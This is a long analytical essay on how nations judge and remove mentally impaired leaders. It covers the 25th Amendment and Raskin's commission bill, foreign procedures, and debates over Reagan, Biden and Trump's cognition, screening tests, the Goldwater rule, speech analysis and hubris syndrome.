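Section 4 allows Congress to create some "other body" by law to take the cabinet's place in the decision. Congress has never done so. Jamie Raskin, a Democratic congressman and former professor of constitutional law, proposed one in 2017. He and Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, proposed one again on 9 October 2020, a week after Trump announced that he had COVID-19. PolitiFact judged then that the Republican-led Senate was unlikely to take the bill up, and it did not become law.

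Raskin introduced another version in April 2026 with 50 Democratic co-sponsors, after Trump had threatened in a post about Iran that a "whole civilization will die tonight". The commission would have 17 members. Four congressional leaders, two from each party, would each appoint two doctors, for a total of four physicians and four psychiatrists. Each party would also choose four former senior officials, and those 16 members would elect the chair. No member could be a serving politician, federal employee or soldier, according to *Stanton, Colleagues Introduce Legislation Establishing Independent Commission on Presidential Capacity* (Office of Rep. Greg Stanton, 2026). Congress could order an examination by a concurrent resolution, which both houses pass and the president can't veto.

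The examination is the bill's most useful feature. In October 1919 Wilson's cabinet knew only what his doctor, Cary Grayson, chose to tell them, and the Twenty-fifth Amendment, had it existed, would not have given them more information. A commission could have sent its own neurologist. But if a president refused to be examined, the members would have to judge him from public appearances and the accounts of others. Raskin's earlier bills allowed the commission to take a refusal into account.

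The commission would replace only the cabinet's role, so the vice president would still have to agree. According to NOTUS's *Democrats Weigh a Fight Over Impeachment or the 25th Amendment*, Raskin told colleagues that impeachment was the better course because it does not depend on Vice President JD Vance. The White House responded to the bill by praising Trump's sharpness and accusing Raskin of covering up Biden's decline.

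On 28 November 2026 a partisan newsletter reported that Democrats were preparing "a legislative tool" to deal with Trump's condition. But Galenti (2026), in *Clinical psychologist begs JD Vance to invoke the 25th Amendment against Trump*, named no new bill and described only Raskin's commission, so the tool is probably a revival of Raskin's proposal.

Democrats take control of both houses when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The April bill lapses with the old Congress, so Raskin would have to reintroduce it. He is in line to chair the House Judiciary Committee (Barker, 2026, *Poised to head the House Judiciary Committee, Raskin considers impeaching Trump*), which would help him get the bill to a vote. But the party's leaders have said that the cost of living comes first, and ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026) reports that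 healthcare will be their early focus.

A bill to create the commission would need a majority in the House and, under present rules, 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump would then have to sign it, or two-thirds of each house would have to override his veto. A Senate with the votes to override him would also have the votes to convict him in an impeachment trial, which wouldn't require Vance's consent. The bill therefore has little use against a sitting president who opposes it. It would have a better chance if the commission began work only under the next president, when neither party could be sure whom it would examine.

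### France, Algeria and New Zealand

France gives the decision to a court. Under Article 7 of its constitution, the government can ask the Constitutional Council to declare the president incapacitated, which the council does by an absolute majority of its members. The president of the Senate takes over temporarily, and if the council finds the incapacity permanent, the country elects a new president. This avoids Tunisia's worst fault, because the person who asks for the ruling doesn't inherit the office. But the procedure still depends on the government asking. In late 1994, when François Mitterrand's doctor thought him unable to do his job, the government came from rival parties, so loyalty can't explain why it didn't go to the council. It was probably easier to wait for the election due within months.

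Algeria's procedure for removing an incapacitated president was close to unworkable. The Constitutional Council had to agree unanimously that the president was too ill to serve, and two-thirds of parliament then had to confirm it. The president appointed the council's chairman and some of its other members. According to Förstl, Abdelaziz Bouteflika had two strokes in 2014 that left him partly paralysed, with slurred speech and impaired thinking. He remained in office for another five years. The army chief did not demand that the council act until March 2019, after weeks of mass protests against Bouteflika's bid for a fifth term. Bouteflika resigned on 2 April, before the council had ruled. The army and the protesters removed him, much as Ben Ali's soldiers had removed Bourguiba, although this time the illness had been obvious for years.

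New Zealand's prime ministers govern only while their party and a majority in parliament support them, so their party colleagues can replace them in an afternoon, for any reason and without a diagnosis. Yet this did not happen in any of the four cases that John Horrocks and his colleagues studied. Joseph Ward resigned less than six weeks before he died, Michael Joseph Savage and Norman Kirk died in office, and voters voted out Robert Muldoon. Muldoon's party had come close to replacing him in 1980, when at one point most of its members of parliament wanted a new leader.

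After losing the election of July 1984, Muldoon at first refused the incoming government's request to devalue the currency, although a run on it had already begun. The governor-general, who represents the monarch, and the head of the prime minister's department had to consider whether to use the last safeguard and dismiss him. He gave way within three days, but his party took another four months to replace him as leader.

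### Medical panels, age limits and term limits

According to the University of Otago's summary of the study, the four New Zealand leaders all resisted limits on their authority, and associates helped to hide their conditions. The researchers propose independent medical assessments before and during a leader's time in office. They also suggest considering term limits, a recall system in which voters could petition to remove a prime minister, and support for investigative journalism. The four leaders were chosen because they were impaired, so the study can't show how often an assessment would wrongly end a capable leader's career.

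Assessments would have helped more in some of these cases than in others. An X-ray showed in August 1938 that Savage had colon cancer. He put off surgery to campaign in that year's election and had the operation a year later. An independent panel would have learned nothing that his own doctors didn't know, but it might have had a duty to tell his party. Kirk swore his doctor to secrecy, but a panel could have refused. On the night Muldoon called his snap election, a party whip had someone let down one of his tyres to keep him from driving home drunk. A yearly examination would have done little about his drinking that night.

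The main objection to a panel is that it would become a political weapon. Raskin's bills illustrate the danger, since one party proposed the last two while it was attacking a particular president. Appointing equal numbers from each party would reduce the risk but not remove it. In a commission of 16 partisans, neither side could elect the chair alone, so they would have to agree on someone or leave the post empty. Giving the doctors a narrower job would also help. They could report whether a leader can remember a briefing, compare options and change his mind, and leave elected officials to decide whether he can govern.

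Leaks are harder to prevent. A leader's medical file is valuable to his rivals and to foreign intelligence services, and 17 commissioners and their staff would be less likely than one doctor to keep it secret. Publishing a short verdict after every examination would reduce the value of a leak, but an unfavourable verdict in the middle of a crisis could encourage an enemy.

A leader who may lose his job over a diagnosis has a reason to avoid getting one. He may leave depression untreated or, like Kennedy, go to a doctor outside the official team. Compulsory tests would catch some of what he hid, though a leader whose condition varied as much as Brezhnev's might pass on a good day. Testing every leader each year, starting before he takes office, would make an examination seem less like an accusation. It would also give doctors a baseline, which they need because a very able person can lose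 considerable mental ability and still score in the normal range.

Age limits avoid these problems because they require no diagnosis that could be disputed or leaked, but they miss most of the cases. A limit of 75 would not have affected Wilson, Eden, Kennedy, Nixon, Andropov or any of the four New Zealanders. It would have removed Mao in 1968 and Bourguiba in 1978, before their final illnesses, but Brezhnev only 11 months before he died. It would also have excluded capable leaders such as Konrad Adenauer, who became West German chancellor at 73 and served until he was 87. The New Zealand researchers prefer medical assessments partly for this reason, and Förstl warns against both ageism and silent tolerance of leaders whose minds are failing. An age limit is still a reasonable precaution where no one else can remove the leader, but where someone can, it is a crude substitute for a medical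 examination.

Term limits apply regardless of age and would have ended the rule of Mao, Brezhnev and Bourguiba much earlier. They don't help when a leader has a stroke in the middle of a term, as Wilson did, and they don't bind a leader who can rewrite them. In 1988 Ben Ali's government abolished the presidency for life, limited presidents to three terms and barred candidates over 70. In 2002, near the end of his third term, a referendum removed the term limit and raised the maximum age to 75.

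## Reagan, Biden and Trump: judging a president's mind from outside

Under Section 4 of the 25th Amendment, the vice president and cabinet judge whether a president can serve. Everyone else has to rely on his public appearances, leaks and whatever his doctors publish. Americans have used that evidence to argue about the mental fitness of three recent presidents. Ronald Reagan left office in 1989, aged 77, and learned five years later that he had Alzheimer's disease. Joe Biden left in 2025, aged 82, after a disastrous debate had ended his campaign for a second term. Donald Trump turned 80 in June 2026, with more than two years left in his second term. No doctor who has examined Biden or Trump has publicly reported that either has dementia or mild cognitive impairment.

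### What people around Reagan saw

In late 1986 the press revealed that Reagan's government had secretly sold weapons to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages. The chief of staff, Donald Regan, lost his job over the scandal, known as Iran-Contra. His successor, Howard Baker, sent two aides, James Cannon and Thomas Griscom, to find out how the White House was working. Cannon interviewed 15 to 20 officials. Most described the president as inattentive and inept, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Removal of Reagan From Office Suggested to Baker* (1988). They said he wouldn't read even short papers and preferred to watch films at home. Cannon began his memo of 1 March 1987 by asking Baker to consider the possibility of applying Section 4 of the 25th Amendment.

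Baker and his aides watched Reagan closely the next day and found him alert. Cannon said he was there, but in Government Executive's *I Assessed a President's Fitness to Serve* (2018), Griscom recalls a lunch that Cannon did not attend. He writes that the group tested Reagan's memory of Iran-Contra and that his answers matched his earlier statements. Such questions are a better test than small talk, but repeating a familiar story requires little judgment.

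The officials who complained were not neutral either. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Untrue, Reagan Says of Reports of a Bid to Remove Him* (1988), Reagan's spokesman dismissed them as assistants of Regan who were about to lose their jobs. Reagan's physician, John Hutton, thought the president sometimes seemed vague about events because people had not told him about them, and he blamed Regan. In the Miller Center's *John Hutton, M.D. Oral History* (2004), Hutton recalls Regan ordering that nobody see the president without first stopping at Regan's desk.

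Snopes collects other observations of Reagan. The television reporter Lesley Stahl thought in 1986 that he did not know who she was, but a few minutes later he seemed fine. Reagan's son Ron was alarmed when his father fumbled with his notes and looked bewildered in a 1984 debate. Another son, Michael, accused Ron of betraying their father to sell a book. Reagan's four main White House doctors told The New York Times in 1997 that they had never doubted his competence, but had not given him cognitive tests in office because they saw no need.

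The best evidence about Reagan's mind comes from the years just after his presidency. In 1989 a horse threw him, and surgeons later drained a pool of blood that was pressing on his brain. From 1990 he took a four-hour set of mental tests every year, and for the first three years the results were normal for his age. The first signs of Alzheimer's appeared in the summer of 1993. On 5 November 1994 his personal physicians announced that he was entering the early stages of the disease (Beahrs, Weiner and colleagues, 1994), and Reagan disclosed it himself the same day in *Text of letter written by President Ronald Reagan* (1994).

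Someone who already had dementia in 1987 would be very unlikely to have passed such thorough tests in 1990, 1991 and 1992. A milder decline while Reagan was in office is harder to rule out, because the doctors had no earlier scores for comparison. Alzheimer's disease begins to change the brain years before it causes symptoms, so Ron Reagan may be right that his father already had it while he was president. Even so, this would not mean it affected his work.

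Critics connect Reagan's mental state with the Iran arms sales more often than with any other decision. He gave the Tower Commission, which investigated the affair, conflicting answers about whether he had approved the first shipment in advance, and finally said that he could not remember. He also had no memory of discussing Iran in hospital in July 1985, a few days after his colon operation. The operation might explain that gap, but not why he let the sales continue for more than a year against the advice of his secretaries of state and defence. He badly wanted the hostages home, and would probably have done the same if he had been healthy.

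### Counting Reagan's words

Berisha, Wang and colleagues (2015) looked for signs of decline in the transcripts of Reagan's news conferences. They compared him with his successor, George H. W. Bush, who had no known diagnosis of Alzheimer's. People with the disease often struggle to find exact words, so they may use a smaller vocabulary, say "thing" where they once used a precise noun, or fill pauses with "well" or "um". The researchers removed the prepared statements and the reporters' questions, then reduced each word to its root, so that "decide" and "decided" counted as one word. They then counted the different words, and the fillers and vague nouns, in samples of equal length.

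Over his presidency, Reagan used fewer different words in his news conferences and more fillers and vague nouns. Bush showed no significant trend in either. *An Empirical Analysis of Popular Press Claims Regarding Linguistic Change* (Coutanche and Paulus, 2018) reports correlations of 0.36 for Reagan and 0.05 for Bush between the order of the news conferences and the count of fillers and vague nouns. The passage of time therefore accounts for only about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in Reagan's count.

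Bush left office at 68 and Reagan entered it at 69, so ordinary ageing could account for some of the difference. The linguist Mark Liberman notes in Language Log's *Early Alzheimer's signs in Reagan's speech* that professional transcribers usually tidy up hesitations, so the official record probably leaves out some fillers.

Reporters also asked Reagan more follow-up questions as his presidency went on (Beckmann 2024). A president will reuse more words when he answers five questions about the budget than when he answers questions on five subjects, even if his vocabulary has not changed. When Beckmann held the number and type of questions constant, the rate at which Reagan used different words stayed steady for all eight years. This seriously undermines half of the original result, though the increase in fillers and vague nouns may still be real.

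Petti, Baker and colleagues (2023) tried the method on 19 more pairs of public figures, with one person in each pair later diagnosed with Alzheimer's. They found no pattern that held across the pairs. Some newer measures did better, including one that calculates the variety of words within a short window that moves along the transcript. A combined score for variety of vocabulary picked up a similar change in two-thirds of the participants. The score is a poor basis for judging one individual because the other third did not show the change.

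Berisha told Snopes that Reagan might have simplified his language deliberately because it was good politics. According to his university's summary, *Reagan speech helps ASU researchers unlock possible early signs of Alzheimer's* (ASU News), the findings do not prove that Reagan's judgment in office suffered.

### Biden's debate and the investigations

On 27 June 2024 Biden, then 81, debated Trump on television. He was hoarse, lost his train of thought and ended a muddled answer about healthcare with "We finally beat Medicare". He gave up his campaign 24 days later. *Biden Reveals What Prompted His 'Terrible Night' During Trump Debate* (Parry, 2026) reports that in his new memoir, *Promise Me, America*, Biden attributes his performance to illness, exhaustion after travelling, and distress about his son Hunter, whom a jury had convicted 16 days earlier. Any of these could cause one bad night,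 so the debate alone is weak evidence of a lasting decline, and testimony about the preceding months matters more.

The journalists Jake Tapper and Alex Thompson interviewed more than 200 people for *Original Sin* (2025). In Michigan Public's *This new book explores how Biden's inner circle kept his mental decline* (2025), Thompson says that they heard of a "functioning" and a "non-functioning" Biden as early as 2019, and that the non-functioning one appeared much more often from 2023. Tapper uses "non-functioning" to mean unable to hold a conversation or recall the names of close colleagues. He says that Biden failed to recognise the actor George Clooney, whom he had known for 15 years, at a fundraiser Clooney was co-hosting. A senior aide who resigned told Tapper and Thompson that the inner circle kept Biden away from cabinet members to hide how far he had declined.

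So many interviews are hard to dismiss, even though some of the sources were Democrats with reason to blame Biden for losing the election. But the symptoms they describe are weaker evidence than they seem, because healthy people also find names harder to recall as they age, and someone who forgets a name may still weigh a decision well. It would be far more serious if a president repeatedly couldn't follow a conversation.

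The Republican majority on the House Oversight Committee (2025) published its own report that October. It accused Biden's aides of hiding his decline and of exercising his powers through the autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. The committee's best point is that Biden's physician, Kevin O'Connor, declared him fit for duty in February 2024 but never gave him a cognitive test. Anita Dunn, a communications adviser, and other senior staff discussed such a test but decided it would be meaningless, according to *House Oversight Committee report details Biden's decline*, a New York Times article in Deccan Herald. After the debate, the chief of staff, Jeff Zients, wanted a full medical work-up. O'Connor and two other aides invoked their constitutional right not to incriminate themselves and refused to testify. This deprived the committee of its most important medical witness, though it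 doesn't prove a cover-up.

The claim that aides made Biden's decisions is much weaker. The committee found gaps in the paperwork and inferred that Biden might not have approved some documents, but the Times article points out that the committee offered no proof that anyone else had decided for him. Using the autopen is not suspicious in itself, since the Justice Department concluded in 2005 that a president may tell a subordinate to apply his signature to a bill.

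House Oversight Committee Democrats (2025) responded with a memo of sworn denials. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff throughout Biden's term, said that the president questioned staff until he reached the limits of their knowledge. Ron Klain, the first chief of staff, described Biden negotiating so well with Senator Joe Manchin that Manchin refused to bargain with him again. The memo presents the 14 witnesses as unanimous, although three had declined to answer. The rest had worked closely with Biden and had their own reputations to protect. Klain left his post in early 2023, so his best examples predate the period when Thompson thinks the decline accelerated.

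Both parties argued most about clemency. Biden pardoned or shortened the sentences of 4,245 people, more than 95% of them in his last three and a half months. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) quotes a person familiar with the process who called it "a mad dash" to find groups to pardon. Zients testified that Biden spent many meetings on the decisions, and Biden says he made every one. The committee's chairman, James Comer, objected that Biden had not considered each person in a group of about 1,500. But Trump also issued a group pardon to more than 1,500 people convicted over the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, and explained that judging each case would be "very, very cumbersome". Presidents can approve a whole group to save time, so an observer can infer little about a president's memory from such a decision.

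The criminal investigation into autopen use by Biden and his aides has not settled the matter. A source told CBS News that prosecutors had dropped it because they could not find a legal basis to continue (*Probe into autopen use by Biden and aides closed*). But on 5 March 2026 Justice Department officials said that it was still active (Washington Examiner, *DOJ officials say Biden autopen investigation has not closed despite reports*, 2026).

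In May 2025, Biden's office challenged critics to name one presidential decision that mental decline had prevented him from making. Biden repeats the challenge in his memoir, as quoted in CP24's *'Hell, I was living it'* (2026), and says he monitored himself carefully. Such self-assessment is poor evidence, as it was with Mao, but the challenge is fair. Tapper and Thompson come closest to answering it. According to Publishers Weekly's *Original Sin*, they blame Biden's chaotic immigration policy on his inability to settle disputes between factions in his government, though healthy presidents with divided parties have also put off settling such disputes.

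Biden's decision to run again is a more plausible example of impaired judgment. Tapper says Biden was shocked when Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, told him that his own pollsters gave him a 5% chance of winning. He had not heard this because two advisers interpreted the polls for him. Relying on them would mislead even a president with a perfect memory, so it explains his persistence at least as well as impairment does.

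### Trump's medical reports

Critics of Trump point to his rambling speeches and violent language. He has also closed his eyes for long stretches of meetings, though he denies falling asleep (Fortune, 2026). His father developed Alzheimer's disease in his eighties (KCUR, 2017). This family history raises Trump's own risk somewhat, but it is not a symptom.

On paper, Trump's cognitive record is better than Reagan's or Biden's, because he took cognitive tests in office and they did not. His doctors reported that he scored 30 out of 30 on the Montreal Cognitive Assessment, a short screening test, in 2018 and 2025. In April 2025 his physician, Sean Barbabella, described his cognitive and physical health as excellent. The White House maintains that he is sharp, and Trump often boasts that he "aced" the tests.

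The White House has been less open about other examinations. Trump had another check-up in May 2026, and his staff did not release even a basic statement in the days that followed. Jonathan Reiner, a cardiologist who treated former vice president Dick Cheney, called this "unimaginable" in remarks quoted by The Daily Beast. Delay by itself is weak evidence of bad news, since a White House may also hold back a harmless but embarrassing finding. But the public can learn less from good results when a president can choose which ones to publish.

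### What a short test can show

The Montreal Cognitive Assessment takes about ten minutes. The patient draws a clock, copies a cube, names animals, subtracts sevens from 100, gives the date and recalls five words after a delay, among other tasks. A score of 26 or more usually counts as normal. Doctors designed the test to find people who need a fuller examination, not to diagnose them or measure their intelligence.

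A perfect score makes moderate dementia very unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence of the abilities a president needs in a crisis. The test does not require him to read a long briefing, notice that an adviser has left something out or abandon a plan he likes. Someone with early frontotemporal dementia may score well while his self-control is failing. A very able person can also decline and still get full marks, and people who take the test repeatedly may improve through practice.

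A bad score can also mislead. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 older politicians take a screening test and 100 of them are impaired. The test has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it detects 80% of those who are impaired, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it correctly clears 90% of those who are not.

| | Impaired | Not impaired | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the test | 80 | 90 | 170 |
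| Passes the test | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Of the 170 politicians who fail, only 80 are impaired, so a failed test is right about 47% of the time. Most failures are false alarms because there are nine healthy people for every impaired one, and even a small error rate among the healthy produces many failures. A pass is more reliable, since only 20 of the 830 who pass, or 2.4%, are impaired.

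The reliability of a failed result depends heavily on who takes the test. If doctors gave it only to politicians whose colleagues had already noticed problems, and 30% of that group were impaired, 77% of those who failed would be impaired. Repeating the test helps less than it might seem, because poor hearing or anxiety could make the same healthy person fail twice. A failed screen should therefore lead to several hours of specialist testing, and it would be reckless to remove a president on the screen alone.

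### The clinicians' statement and the Goldwater rule

Thirty-six physicians and mental health professionals called on 30 April 2026 for Trump's lawful removal on medical grounds. Two Democratic senators had the statement entered in the Congressional Record, and Peace and Health Blog's *Medical Experts Declare President Trump Too Unstable to Remain in Office* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories list disorganised speech, factual confusion, apparent sleepiness at public events, grandiose beliefs, poor impulse control and as many as 150 social media posts in one night. They say that his condition has worsened since a similar statement in 2024, and that they would have to find him unable to serve if asked under the Twenty-fifth Amendment.

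The signatories acknowledge that none of them examined Trump, and they give no diagnosis. Some of their observations are medical, such as sleepiness and loss of coherence. Others, such as his claims to unlimited authority and his threats against opponents, could equally describe a ruthless politician. The signatories call their statement non-political, but they do not separate these two kinds of evidence. The statement refers to a group of neurologists and psychiatrists, yet judging by the signatories' printed titles, only one had taught neurology, one is a neuropsychiatrist and one is a professor of geriatrics. It also exaggerates the nuclear danger by describing more than 5,000 American warheads as ready to launch, although that number includes retired and stored weapons.

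According to Medical Brief, the psychiatrist Henry Abraham, one of the signatories, told The BMJ that they spoke out partly because of Trump's sole authority over nuclear weapons and his threat against Iran on 7 April. The threat is the closest they come to citing a specific act. But Trump had already threatened North Korea with "fire and fury" in 2017, so the post about Iran does not clearly depart from his earlier conduct and could be reckless without being a symptom of impairment. The statement also mentions sudden changes of strategy but does not trace any of them to impairment.

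Psychiatrists who speak in this way break the Goldwater rule, which forbids members of the American Psychiatric Association to give a professional opinion on a public figure they have not examined. In 1964 a magazine asked psychiatrists about Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate for president. More than 1,000 of about 2,000 doubted his mental fitness, according to MindSite News' *Donald Trump is Mentally Unfit and Should be Removed from Office* (2026). Goldwater sued for libel and won, and the association adopted the rule in 1973. In 2017 its ethics committee interpreted the rule to cover any professional opinion about a person's speech or behaviour, even if it includes no diagnosis.

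Supporters of the Goldwater rule argue that psychiatrists who haven't examined a politician can't ask about sleep, medicines or family history, and may mistake a performance for a symptom. Many of the psychiatrists who judged Goldwater simply disliked his politics. Careless diagnoses also teach the public to treat mental illness as an insult, and may make patients wonder what their own psychiatrist thinks of them.

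Opponents of the rule reply that an examination isn't always the best evidence. A president's thousands of hours of public speech may reveal more than an hour with a doctor, whom a patient can charm. Governments also ask psychiatrists to profile foreign leaders they have never met. The rule may silence the people best qualified to comment while leaving journalists and rival politicians free to do so. The 2026 signatories argued that their duty to warn the public of danger outweighs the rule.

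The opponents have a good case for letting psychiatrists describe a change in behaviour and explain which tests could clarify it. The association already allows members to discuss psychiatric questions in general terms. The case for declaring a president unfit from a distance is much weaker, because that conclusion requires comparing him with his earlier self and ruling out possible causes, which only an examination can do. Medical titles may also give a political judgment more authority than the evidence justifies.

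### Video clips and automated speech analysis

Most voters who judge a president's mind rely on short videos. S. Jay Olshansky, who studies ageing at the University of Illinois Chicago, argues that such clips are poor evidence. Whoever makes a clip selects it from hours of speech. A president who talks in public for ten hours a week and stumbles once an hour gives his opponents ten clips a week, whether or not he stumbles more than he did five years ago. His supporters can assemble an equally misleading set of good moments. This objection applies less to Biden's debate, because viewers saw all of it, but the debate still showed him on only one night.

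Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing recordings before they know what is in them. Coutanche and Paulus did this for Trump, with 48 unscripted interviews on Fox News between 2011 and 2017. They applied the Reagan measures to the first 1,000 words he spoke in each. Fillers and vague nouns increased over time, with a correlation of 0.41, which was not significantly different from Reagan's 0.36. The number of different words did not change. The increase had begun before Trump announced his candidacy in 2015, so neither the campaign nor the presidency can explain it. Coutanche and Paulus warn that nobody has validated these counts as measures of mental ability and that they should not be used to infer cognitive change. Their data end in 2017, when Trump was 71.

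Newer systems analyse the sound of speech as well as the words. *Integrating acoustic, prosodic, and phonological features for automatic Alzheimer's detection*, from April 2026, trains a model on 108 recordings and tests it on 48 more. In each recording, a person with Alzheimer's disease or a healthy person of similar age describes the same drawing of a kitchen scene. The researchers then test the model on a separate collection that includes people with mild cognitive impairment. Giving everyone the same task removes much of the variation that complicated the Reagan study, but it also makes the results hard to apply to a president, who chooses his subjects, repeats lines he has used for years and speaks to win an argument.

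Very early decline is the hardest to detect. *Declines in Connected Language Are Associated with Very Early Mild Cognitive Impairment* found that people with very early impairment lost fluency faster than others when the researchers counted pauses, repetitions, revisions and false starts together. An earlier study of nine adults had found no such difference. Even an accurate system would produce many false alarms if it scanned every politician, for the same reason that a ten-minute test does. A hostile government or campaign could also publish the worst result.

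Liberman has proposed giving thousands of ordinary people in their sixties and seventies the same simple task at each medical check-up and recording a minute or two of their speech. The recordings would show how much speech normally changes with age. If a president's yearly examination included the same task, his doctors could also compare his speech with his earlier recordings.

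## Hubris syndrome: whether power itself impairs judgment

David Owen thinks that holding power can change a leader's personality and impair his judgment, even if his brain is healthy. He calls this change hubris syndrome, after the Greek word for a pride that despises other people, and says it makes leaders grandiose, reckless and contemptuous of advice. Owen published an article on the idea in 2006, according to his website's *Introduction to the topic of Hubris Syndrome*. The best-known version is a 2009 article in the medical journal *Brain*, which he wrote with the Duke psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson.

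### A change acquired in office

Owen and Davidson describe hubris syndrome as a disorder of holding power, especially power that comes with overwhelming success, lasts for years and meets few constraints (reported in Jarrett, 2009, *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*). Unlike dementia, which becomes more common with age and does not lift when the patient retires, hubris syndrome can begin in a leader's forties and should fade after he loses power. Tony Blair, one of Owen's main examples, became British prime minister at 43 and left at 54.

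Owen also rules out the diagnosis in anyone who already has a mental illness or brain damage. In *Speech by the Rt Hon Lord Owen* (2010), he says he excluded even leaders with a history of depression, because the manic phases of bipolar disorder are hard to recognise from a biography. The exclusion keeps hubris syndrome separate from other conditions, but it leaves out many of the leaders whose judgment is most in doubt. By definition, Wilson could not have had it after his stroke, and in Eden's case Owen blames illness and drugs.

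The claim that the syndrome fades after a leader leaves office has weak support. Owen thought that George W. Bush's hubris seemed to fade in retirement, but that Blair was as carried away three years after leaving office as he had been in power. Selten (2023), in *Consider the hubris syndrome for inclusion in our classification systems*, largely supports Owen but knows of no study that has followed such leaders systematically. He says anecdotes suggest that their lack of self-criticism often persists. Former leaders also have fewer chances to be reckless, so they could seem to recover even if their personalities stayed the same.

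### The fourteen criteria

The Brain article lists 14 criteria, which fall roughly into four groups. Owen and Davidson call five of them unique because they do not appear in the standard American psychiatric manual's descriptions of personality disorders.

- Power and image: the leader sees the world mainly as a place to exercise power and seek glory, acts in ways that make him look good, and cares too much about presentation.
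- Self and mission: he talks like a messiah, identifies himself with the nation (unique), refers to himself in the third person or as "we" (unique), and believes that he can personally achieve almost anything.
- Accountability: he trusts his own judgment too much and despises advice, thinks he answers to History or God and not to colleagues or voters, and is certain that this higher court will vindicate him (unique).
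- Conduct: he loses touch with reality, often while becoming isolated. He is restless, reckless and impulsive (unique), lets moral conviction override practicality, cost and outcome (unique), and fails because he neglects the details of policy.

A leader qualifies if he meets at least three of the 14 criteria, including at least one of the five unique ones. This is a low threshold, since 280 of the 364 possible sets of three criteria would qualify. Two leaders could have the syndrome without sharing any symptoms. A politician who chases good publicity, worries too much about his image and says "we" when he means himself would qualify, even if all his decisions were sound.

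### Presidents and prime ministers over a century

Owen and Davidson applied the criteria to the 18 US presidents from Theodore Roosevelt to George W. Bush, and to the British prime ministers of the same hundred years. They relied on biographies and other accounts and did not examine anyone. They judged that one president (Bush) and four prime ministers (David Lloyd George, Neville Chamberlain, Margaret Thatcher and Blair) had developed the syndrome.

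Owen thought Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had hubristic traits but not the syndrome. Theodore Roosevelt and Lyndon Johnson also had such traits, but possible bipolar disorder ruled out the diagnosis. Clement Attlee, Harold Macmillan and John Major were among the prime ministers who did not acquire the syndrome. Owen and Davidson noted some early signs in Gordon Brown, who was still in office, but did not reach a conclusion.

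Both the criteria and the list of cases had changed within a year. *What makes "a new mental illness"?* (MacSuibhne, 2009) reports that in 2008 Owen used 13 symptoms and required three or four of them. At that time he named only Lloyd George, Thatcher, Bush and Blair. Chamberlain may well belong on the list, but his later addition shows how easily the diagnoses can change when the same people write and apply the criteria.

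Thatcher, who was prime minister from 1979 to 1990, is a good test of how much depends on the reader.

| Criterion | Evidence for it | Another reading |
|---|---|---|
| Royal "we" (unique) | When her first grandchild was born, she announced, "We have become a grandmother." | Advisers had told her in 1981 to say "we", not "I", about the government's achievements. |
| Recklessness (unique) | In 1982 she sent a fleet 8,000 miles to retake the Falkland Islands from Argentina. | Argentina had invaded, and the gamble succeeded. |
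| Moral conviction over practicality (unique) | She imposed a flat-rate local tax, the poll tax, although her chancellor had warned against it. | Her cabinet and Parliament both approved it. |
| Contempt for advice | Her deputy, Geoffrey Howe, resigned in 1990 over her attitude to Europe. | The two had a real disagreement about policy. |

Readers who accept the middle column will find four criteria, three of them unique, while those who accept the last column will find none. In *Mental states and political decisions*, the war historian Lawrence Freedman (2011) points out that if the Falklands expedition had failed, people would still be debating Thatcher's recklessness. But he agrees that she showed hubristic tendencies, especially in her last years when dealing with Germany and Europe. That timing fits Owen's theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that William Whitelaw, the senior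 colleague whom Owen credits with restraining her, had left the cabinet by then.

### The ratio of "we" to "I"

If power changes how leaders think, it might also change how they talk. *Linguistic biomarkers of Hubris syndrome* (Garrard, Rentoumi and colleagues, 2014) compared transcripts of Thatcher and Blair, whom Owen, a co-author, had judged hubristic, with transcripts of Major, whom he had not. The team measured how often each leader said "we" compared with "I", which words became more or less frequent over time, and the entropy of the language, which is higher when the next word is harder to predict.

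Thatcher and Blair used "we" more often relative to "I" throughout their time in office than Major did at any point in his. The entropy of all three leaders' speech fluctuated, but it showed sustained rises in Thatcher's and Blair's during the periods when they were supposedly hubristic. Medical Xpress' *Lady Thatcher and Tony Blair used 'hubristic language', research finds* (2013) dates the change in Blair's speech to the months before the invasion of Iraq.

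The entropy result supports Owen better than the pronouns do. If Thatcher and Blair already favoured "we" when they took office, years of power can't have caused the habit. "I" and "me" also became more frequent in Blair's speech over time, the opposite of what a growing royal "we" would produce. Major was the only leader the study used for comparison, so any difference could come from his personal way of speaking.

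Magyari, Pléh and Forgács (2022), in *The Hungarian hubris syndrome*, studied four prime ministers, two of whom served more than one term. They collected 454 short replies and interventions from the Hungarian parliament between 1998 and 2018, choosing types of speech that aides were unlikely to have written in advance. Hungarian speakers usually drop the pronoun and show "I" or "we" in the verb ending, so the researchers counted verb endings as well as pronouns. The table gives the share of first-person forms that were plural.

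| Prime minister and term | Pronouns | Verb endings |
|---|---|---|
| Viktor Orbán, 1998–2002 | 42% | 32% |
| Péter Medgyessy, 2002–2004 | 31% | 32% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2004–2006 | 23% | 30% |
| Ferenc Gyurcsány, 2006–2009 | 54% | 45% |
| Gordon Bajnai, 2009–2010 | 38% | 36% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2010–2014 | 57% | 46% |
| Viktor Orbán, 2014–2018 | 54% | 40% |

Orbán and Gyurcsány both used "we" more in their second terms, and the increase remained after the researchers accounted for differences between individual speeches. Because the study compares each man with his earlier self, it is better evidence of an acquired change than the British study.

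The evidence still has several weaknesses. Gyurcsány's first-term figure for pronouns comes from only 26 words. Orbán had been out of office for eight years before his second term, so any hubris from his first should have faded. His use of "we" did not increase again in his third term, after four more years of almost unchecked power. Magyari and colleagues suggest that the effect had already peaked. But Orbán had also returned in 2010 with a two-thirds majority in parliament, and he may have said "we" more often because he was speaking for more supporters.

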